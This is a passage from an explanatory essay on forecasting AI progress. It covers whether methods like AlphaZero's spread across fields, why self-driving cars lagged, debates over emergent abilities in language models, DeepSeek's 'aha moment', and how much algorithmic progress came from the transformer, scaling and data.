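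Other researchers quickly adopted AlphaFold after DeepMind released its code in 2021, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the approach to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. By 2025, biologists could look up a predicted shape for most known proteins in a free database of more than 200 million predictions. Predictions were still less reliable for RNA, for how antibodies bind their targets, and for proteins that switch between several shapes. AlphaFold had solved much of one problem in biology, but drug developers still had to test whether a molecule was safe and effective in people.

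### Methods that spread and systems that don't

The methods behind AlphaGo and AlexNet were soon used for other tasks, although AlphaGo itself couldn't play chess and AlexNet couldn't read a protein sequence. Brundage drew this distinction between methods and systems in 2016, when he wrote that progress had mostly been towards "general approaches for building narrow systems", which need not bring general systems any closer.

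AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, is the clearest example of one method succeeding in several games at once. It used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Starting from only the rules, it reached superhuman strength in all three within 24 hours of training, though it used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so learning Go did not make AlphaZero better at chess.

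How quickly a method spread to a new field seems to have depended on what was available in that field. The dates in the table are when each result became public.

| Method | Earlier success | Later success | Gap | What the later field had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Photographs, 2012 | Predicting Go moves, late 2014 | 2 years | Millions of positions from human games |
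| Convolutional networks | Photographs, 2012 | First AlphaFold, 2018 | 6 years | Known structures, related sequences and a way to fold the chain |
| Learning by self-play alone | Go, October 2017 | Chess and shogi, December 2017 | 2 months | Rules of the game |
| Attention-based networks | Translation, 2017 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 3 years | Known structures, related sequences and geometry built into the network |

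Self-play moved to chess and shogi in two months because a computer can generate unlimited practice games and determine who won. No simulator could do this for proteins, so researchers needed decades of laboratory results and a design that suited the problem. The table covers only four cases, all of them successes, so it can't show how often a method fails to spread.

Some ideas moved between fields without DeepMind. Tree search spread from Go to planning and scheduling, and convolutional networks to face recognition. Shogi programmers developed a small neural network that scored positions quickly on ordinary processors, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, adopted it in 2020. Progress from better algorithms has still been uneven. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that in many areas of computing, better algorithms help as much as doubling computing power every one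 to two years would, while some areas stagnate.

A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have expected AlphaGo's methods to work in other board games, but would have been wrong to expect AlphaGo itself to improve at anything other than Go. This evidence applies less well to language models, because a single trained model can write code, answer medical questions and play some chess.

### Self-driving cars

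Driving also seemed to have an early breakthrough. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across roughly 140 miles of desert, and the best entrant drove just over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google began a self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years.

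Developers of self-driving cars adopted convolutional networks soon after AlexNet, and the cars became much better at recognising pedestrians, signs and other vehicles. Driverless travel came more slowly. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, didn't offer rides without a driver to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Several competitors gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

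The required reliability explains much of the delay. AlexNet won its contest even though it got one photograph in six wrong. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and its developers need to cut that to one every million miles, which requires five tenfold improvements. If mistakes fell by 40% a year, the rate at which ImageNet errors fell after AlexNet, each tenfold improvement would take about four and a half years, and all five would take more than twenty. So even a lasting speedup as large as the one in image recognition could leave a usable product decades away.

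Testing self-driving cars is also slow. American drivers have about 1.3 fatal injuries per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them roughly 240 million miles without a death. Simulation helps only if the simulated traffic is realistic, which was not an issue for AlphaZero.

Waymo's service grew fast once its cars could run without a driver. It provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and more than 250,000 by April 2025, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. A graph of weekly driverless rides would show a sudden breakthrough in those two years, much as the Atlantic speed record did when aircraft became able to fly the whole way. The graph would miss earlier improvements, because a car that needs its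 driver to take over every thousand miles provides no driverless rides, even if it needed this every ten miles a few years before.

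## Whether sudden abilities in language models are real

Language models can seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get larger. Small and medium-sized models fail nearly every question of some kind, but a large one of the same design gets many of them right. If these jumps are real, AI could advance suddenly without a new idea, just because a developer trained a bigger model. Forecasters would also get little warning from the smaller models' scores.

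### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As models get larger, their scores on a test of the ability stay near chance up to some size and then rise well above chance. The paper measured size by the computing power used in training or by the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

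On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only when models reached around 100 billion parameters.

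These thresholds vary between models. LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic. It can also be hard to tell whether a missing ability needs a new idea. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020 its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Two years later Google's PaLM beat chance with the same general design and 540 billion parameters. More computing power was enough, but anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation would have expected the ability to need a new idea.

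BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests, came with a score for how sudden an improvement is, called "breakthroughness". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula, which for a rising score amounts to:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step

The typical step is the square root of the median squared difference in score between models of neighbouring sizes. Suppose five models, from smallest to largest, score 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 60%. The range is 58 points and the typical step is 1 point, so breakthroughness, the range divided by the typical step, is 58. If the scores had climbed from 2% to 60% in equal steps of 14.5 points, breakthroughness would be 4.

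The formula is very sensitive to how flat the early scores are. If the first four models had scored 2%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 2.3%, breakthroughness would be 580, ten times higher, even though the jump would not be ten times larger. A test that gives no credit for near misses will often produce flat early scores like these.

### Ten digits

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets a mark only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

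chance of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

When p is 0.5, the model gets about 0.1% of answers right. At 0.8 it gets 11%, and at 0.95 it gets 60%. Counted in digits, the same three models average 5, 8 and 9.5 correct out of ten, which looks like steady improvement. (Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the curves have much the same shape as the published ones.)

A short test makes the jump look even sharper. The weakest of the three models gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

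Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence Wei had collected from BIG-bench came from two ways of scoring, exact match and multiple choice.

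Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even though the answer is a single letter. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20, then 0.30, then 0.40 as it grows, while the most probable wrong option stays at 0.35. If only the model's top choice is marked, it scores 0, 0 and then 1. For LaMDA, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced these marks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

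Researchers could also create apparent jumps by changing how they scored a model. Small networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when an answer counted as correct only if several characters in a row were right.

### What the scoring doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise sharply, or why. The ten-digit example has the same limitation. It shows how a rise in digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95 produces a sudden jump in the exact-match score, but forecasting the jump still requires predicting the rise in digit accuracy.

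The all-or-nothing score is also the right one for some purposes. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person. If a customer needs the whole answer to be correct, a model that goes from 0.1% to 60% fully correct answers has become useful quite suddenly, even if the share of correct digits rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they don't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

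Smoother scoring doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares the performance of saved versions of models with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Performance on MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared with ordinary marks, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score. The LaMDA result came from different tests and plotted performance against size instead of loss, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but together they rule out the conclusion that every jump is an artefact of scoring. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the mirage argument had not fully explained away emergence, and *Agentic Large Language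 Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

A threshold in training loss could help forecasters, since loss falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power. However, they would first have to know the threshold for the ability they cared about, and the usual way to find it is to train a model that crosses it and see the ability appear.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

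A model can improve gradually overall while learning each skill suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills and facts, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful for a large share of text and others for very little, and a model learns the most useful ones first.

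In their theory, the usefulness of skills follows a power law. The k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to

1 / k^(α + 1)

and once a model has learned the first n skills, its avoidable loss is proportional to 1 / n^α. If α is 0.4, the tenth skill comes up about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. Each doubling of the number of skills removes about a quarter of the remaining avoidable loss. A graph of the average loss is therefore smooth, because each new skill moves it only slightly. A skill that matters for one prediction in 10,000 barely affects the average, but someone who tests only that skill will see the model go from failure to success.

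Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that a network's average loss can fall smoothly while it learns individual skills suddenly. In each of the task's 500 subtasks, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell along a smooth power law.

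The results were less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked how well the Pythia models, a family of open models trained at many sizes, predicted about 10 million pieces of text. On some pieces, the prediction error dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on several skills, but concede that a process with no separate skills might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

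If the theory is right, a test improves suddenly when it depends on one skill, or on several skills that the model learns at about the same time. The theory also suggests that the improvement can be forecast from how often relevant examples appear in the training data. Suppose a model needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill. It needs a billion training examples in total if one in a million is relevant, and ten billion if one in ten million is. This could work for a narrow skill such as continuing a numbered list. It is much harder to count how often text on the internet helps with running a chemistry experiment, so the method doesn't yet help with most claims about transforming a field.

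Later research supports parts of this account. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites two recent studies. One measured a model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that didn't show in the average. The other found that models learned the parts of a task before the whole, so someone who knew the parts could watch for them.

Warning signs may also appear inside the model. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the task. This differs from "grokking", in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones.

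### The part played by chance

A "seed" determines the random parameters a model starts training with. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of size and luck by comparing Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They checked versions of the models saved throughout training.

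One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once. At the smaller sizes, models with some seeds never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, models with all ten seeds did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the point in training when they did still varied randomly from seed to seed. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions. Since this measure gives partial credit, all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the jump.

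Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Each model has many "attention heads", which assign a weight to every earlier word or symbol. Before the jump, the important heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, some put most of it on the symbol just before the current one, and others on the place to copy from. These patterns are sparse, meaning only a few earlier symbols matter. A head contributes little until it puts weight on roughly the right ones.

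To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers copied the later attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump. That recovered most of the missing performance, with the rest of the model unchanged. In a separate artificial task, they nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern from the start, and the model learned smoothly and almost at once. So a method that helped models find such patterns could make some abilities appear sooner. An alternative to attention learned the pattern far more efficiently in one artificial task, but nobody knows whether this would carry over to ordinary text.

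Luck can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose models of four sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning a skill. Across many training runs with different random seeds, the success rate rises steadily with size. But developers usually train only one large model of each size, which gives a 71% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, most often at the third size. A forecaster could give good odds for each size without being able to say which model would be the first to succeed.

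These experiments used simple tasks and small models (the largest GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study). They show that abrupt learning does happen during training, but not that a broad ability such as doing research would arrive in the same way, since it presumably depends on many skills.

Evidence from larger models suggests that average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Owen, who extrapolated average scores on MMLU and BIG-bench to models with ten times more computing power and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Another group predicted average errors across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. But GPT-4, with an estimated ten times the computing power of GPT-3.5, did far better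 than it on Hindsight Neglect, a single task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome. The paper concludes that dramatic jumps are rare and may be artefacts of measurement. That seems fair for averages, though an error of 20 points could still hide what many people would call a breakthrough.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare. They say that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably, even though current trends are consistent with continued improvement up to 2030. They think progress could plausibly slow down, stay steady or accelerate dramatically over that period.

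### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described what looked like a different kind of sudden ability. Its researchers had trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, using fixed rules to assign rewards. They had not taught it to reflect or started by showing it worked examples of good reasoning. According to *Understanding Aha Moments*, the model began to recheck its work partway through an answer and start again, in a strikingly human tone. One answer included the words "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment".

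The training method, called GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the others score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the wording of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If the model is right more often when it checks its work, checking should become more common without anyone asking for it.

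However, the starting model may already have been able to reflect. *Understanding Aha Moments* cites Liu and colleagues, who found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. In another replication, by Xie and colleagues, the model learned to correct itself but never used phrases like "Wait, wait".

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) measured this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question in a set of visual mathematics problems and searched them for words such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". These words appeared in about 6% of answers before reinforcement learning, and in 6.6% and 12% of answers from two versions that other teams had trained further. Both trained versions scored higher overall than the original on the same problems, but their answers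 containing these words were slightly less accurate, with 19.0% and 18.7% correct compared with 20.2% for the original. The reflective phrases therefore don't seem to be the reason for the improvement.

### Testing whether an "aha" helps

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro made the most detailed test of this. They count a change of approach as a true aha moment only if it is new and helps on a problem that earlier versions of the model failed. They trained three models with GRPO, saved versions along the way and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Fewer than 2% of samples met the full definition, against the 6.3% or so that contained any change of approach. The table gives their results for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

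| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Answers with a change of approach | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0%, 35.0% | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61.6%, 66.4% | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.2%, 48.4% | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Models may change approach mostly on hard problems, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that changing approach does harm. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem, the smallest model's accuracy gap between answers that changed approach and those that didn't shrank from about 18 points to about 8. That suggests difficulty explains more than half of the gap, but not all of it. The other tasks add little evidence, because results on the crosswords were mixed and the model almost never solved a sliding-block puzzle, whether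 or not it changed approach.

Prompting a model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so. The researchers took the smallest model's answers, added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step", and had it try again. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain was larger among the fifth of answers the model had been least sure of. Some of the benefit may have come from having another try. On the crosswords, the gain was under half a point.

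These models were small and trained briefly, so larger ones trained for longer might still make useful changes of approach. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the full reasoning model that followed R1-Zero, on the mathematics problems. GPT-4o was less accurate when it changed approach, and DeepSeek-R1 changed approach too rarely in that test for a reliable comparison. The detector relied on explicit phrases and visible changes of plan, so it would miss changes of approach that weren't explicit in a model's output.

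### What a forecaster can learn from an "aha"

The figures in the table limit how much these moments could have contributed to the models' improvement. For the Llama model, 5.0% of answers contained a change of approach and 28.2% of those were right, so correct answers with an "aha" made up about 1.4% of all its answers, while training raised its accuracy by about 8 points. For the two Qwen models, such answers made up about 0.4%, against gains of 4 to 5 points. These comparisons are rough because the shares cover all stages of training and several settings, but most of the improvement must have come from answers with no visible "aha".

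A visible "aha" shows that a model can write as if it is reconsidering, and perhaps that its training allowed long answers. It is weak evidence that the ability is new, because the model may have written the same phrases before training. A model can also learn this style by imitating another model. The "aha" models in *Understanding Aha Moments* had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and often began sentences with "Wait" or "Hmm". A small model could pick up those habits without reasoning as well as the model it copied.

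A forecaster who reads about a model's "aha moment" should therefore ask for the model's accuracy before and after training, on problems it hasn't seen and with the same number of attempts, preferably across several training runs. Scores show that reasoning models have made large gains since late 2024, and a transcript of one clever answer adds very little to that evidence.

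## How much of AI progress comes from a few ideas

Developers have improved language models partly by buying more computing power and partly by using it more efficiently. If most of the efficiency gains came from a few ideas, one more idea could plausibly transform the field. That is less likely if the gains came from thousands of small refinements, or from something other than ideas.

### Measuring an idea in computing power

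Training efficiency describes how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If one design needs 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score and a new design needs 25, the new design is four times as efficient. A developer who keeps using 100 units gets a model as good as the old design would have produced with 400.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* compared hundreds of published models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Estimates like this are hard to reconcile with the models' designs. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that efficiency now improves tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but he finds their designs fairly similar.

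In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. The biggest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales the model's internal numbers. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain.

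These gains overlap, so multiplying separately measured gains exaggerates what the ideas achieved together. Based on the separate tests, four of the newer parts should have brought a combined 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold (or 2.7-fold when calculated a different way). The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

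The researchers also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before transformers. At small scale, the transformer with all its newer parts was 7.9 times more efficient. Other research provided estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and "mixture of experts" (using only part of the network for each piece of text). Together, these multiplied the gain by slightly less than ten, bringing the total to about 76-fold and leaving a gap of 290-fold.

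### Why the transformer's advantage grows

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text in order and carries forward a running memory of it. A transformer uses attention to draw directly on any earlier part of the text. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured their loss, or prediction error. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can fully predict text. They found that the rest falls with computing power, C, approximately as follows:

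transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

Ten times more computing power cuts the transformer's avoidable loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The LSTM would need about 24 times more to match the transformer's improvement, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its training computing power. If the advantage starts at 8-fold, it grows to roughly 20-fold after one such increase, 48-fold after two and 116-fold after three.

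On these curves, the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at the training budgets of 2017, and 352 times more efficient at the 2023 budgets of about 10²² arithmetic operations.

The benefit of a second idea also grew with scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times more computing power would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that both should grow about tenfold. This correction produced another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, if developers had been following the 2020 rule. All the other ideas together contributed a 2.6-fold gain.

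Multiplying the three gives a total of about 3,360-fold, which matches a revised version of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 gives 6,930. Because the gains multiply, the researchers measure each one's share of the total by its logarithm, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. By this measure, the transformer supplied 72% of the gains they could account for. Its share of the full 22,000-fold estimate would be 59%.

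These totals are very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the calculation as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also cite work suggesting that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, so a total close to that estimate proves little. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure, although few people have studied how best to train LSTMs at different sizes, and better tuning might reduce that advantage.

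### One idea or more computing power

Yudkowsky and Byrnes could fairly cite this result as evidence for the insight view. One design change contributed more than all the others combined, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came in rare leaps separated by long periods of refinement.

The paper's findings could also support the view that computing power drives progress. At 10¹⁶ training operations, the total algorithmic gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring from better hardware in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the paper's earlier figures, gives a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, compared with 155-fold if training budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

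There is no single correct way to split the credit, because the transformer would have been a useful but much smaller improvement without larger budgets, and developers would have got far less from those budgets without it. The two views differ on what would happen if budgets stopped growing. If most gains depend on scale, measured efficiency would improve much more slowly, even if researchers kept finding ideas as often as before.

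Measured efficiency can rise steadily without a steady flow of new ideas. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then found nothing new until 2025. The usual way of measuring progress would still show algorithms improving throughout, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs would keep growing with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever larger models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

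This may explain an odd result in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper attributes a sevenfold gain, about 20% of the total, to the transformer, and finds no clear slowdown in progress after the transformer's release. (Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold gain from the same research.) If the transformer's advantage kept growing, some of the later progress also came from it.

### The case for better data

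In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters have mistaken better training data for better algorithms. Developers used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages. They now use carefully selected text, examples written by paid experts, and exercises generated by other models, much of it similar to the tasks used to test the models. He also attributes part of reinforcement learning's success to data. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward it, and better data helped models reach that point.

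Millidge suggested testing this by combining old and new designs with old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using seven published model designs and seven public text collections dating from 2019 to 2025. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest model design a 3.7-fold gain. These multiply to 44-fold, but the yearly rate they report for changing both comes to only about 15-fold over six years, so here too the separate gains overlap.

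Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for the largest models. A small model can't learn much, so its developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one can benefit from a lot of mediocre text. They also think that many design changes were valuable mainly because they stopped huge training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Experiments with small models capture little or none of that benefit.

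Byrnes offers a rougher breakdown based on nanochat, a small model from Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for a factor of 8, better learning algorithms for a factor of 5, and fitting the calculations to particular chips for a factor of 2.5. He didn't check these figures in detail, so they show only that his account is possible.

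He also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore the share to 60%, their work is useful, but calling it a 1.5-fold efficiency gain would count part of the new chips' contribution twice.

| Breakdown | Starting point | Measure of performance | Gain from designs and methods | Gain from data |
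|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | Loss on one kind of text | 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets | Not tested; most older web collections within 3-fold of each other |
| Byrnes | GPT-2 | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 5-fold, plus 2.5-fold from fitting calculations to chips | 8-fold |
| Patel and Han | GPT-2's design and data | Ten easy benchmarks | 3.7-fold | 12-fold |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each breakdown leaves out. The last two start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they exclude the switch to transformers, the biggest gain in the first. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so better data couldn't affect their results.

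Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains since 2019 to applying the transformer and the Chinchilla correction at larger scale, while Millidge attributes most of them to data. Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training budgets, which supports Millidge's view. But studies that tried to leave out models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress, which better data may not be enough to explain. Neither explanation requires many new ideas about how models learn.

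### Hanson's evidence from citations

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson proposed another test of whether AI depends unusually heavily on big ideas. Important papers attract more citations, so if a field advances by rare leaps, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He cites a paper in *Science* reporting that citations follow the same pattern in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that the most cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations. If citations track progress, no single idea should account for close to 72% of it.

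Hanson hadn't measured machine learning separately, though. He expected it to look like other fields and offered the comparison as something that could change his mind. He acknowledges that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field. For example, the best idea in one field might bring a 2-fold gain and the next best 1.9-fold, while in another field the top two bring 350-fold and 4-fold gains. If researchers cite papers by rank alone, both fields will have the same citation pattern. Hanson thinks this would be surprising, but the transformer looks like a case of it. The citation evidence is therefore weaker than a direct measurement of what each idea contributed, even one as uncertain as Gundlach and colleagues'.

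Hanson argues more convincingly in the same interview that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work. The transformer needed faster chips, more text and the techniques that kept large training runs stable. These arrived over several years, so even a very important idea produced gradual progress.

### Whether anyone could have known in 2017

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and some of its importance was measurable even in small models. In a small-scale comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer without later refinements was about six times more efficient than an LSTM. None of the other changes they tested even doubled efficiency.

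It was harder to see that the advantage would grow, because that required training both designs at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2017, so a well-equipped laboratory of the time could have run similar ones. However, it would have lacked the years of later research that taught Gundlach and colleagues how to tune a transformer. A researcher with very little compute might have seen no advantage, because the two designs perform equally at around 10¹³ operations if the fitted curves also hold well below the range used to fit them.

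The Chinchilla correction would have been much harder to spot early. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain was only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.4-fold at 10²² and nearly 18-fold at 10²⁴. Byrnes suggests that researchers didn't find the mistake until 2022 because it had mattered little before then and because exposing it took many expensive training runs.

Researchers may be underrating other ideas for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites higher estimates from two studies, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, with the advantage still growing in both. Forethought expects such ideas to become easier to find as budgets grow. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by enough to make the advantage obvious.

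A forecaster judging a new method should therefore check how its advantage changes across several training budgets. Suppose one method gives a 3-fold advantage at every scale, while another starts at 1.5-fold and grows as the transformer's advantage did. The second overtakes the first after one tenfold increase in computing power and reaches about 50-fold after four such increases. An advantage can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps when computing power is limited, but that developers with enough computing power do best not to filter.

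## Whether the gains of reasoning models spread across domains

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and AI progress sped up around that time on several widely used measures. Mathematics and programming clearly gained, as expected from training that rewards answers a program can check. It is harder to tell how much other domains gained. Domains can differ in how good AI is at them, how fast it improves, and when its progress speeds up, and evidence about one of these differences is often a poor guide to the other two.

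### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures. The first two were its own capabilities index, the ECI, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. The third was an index combining several sets of mathematics problems, from contest questions to FrontierMath. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual coding problems.

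They fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola. Another, the "reasoning split", used one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Because the two lines don't have to meet, this curve allows a jump as well as a change in the rate of progress.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months. They then repeated this through the later data, adding one data point each time. Their broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included keeping only models that set records and keeping only the main numbered releases from three large companies.

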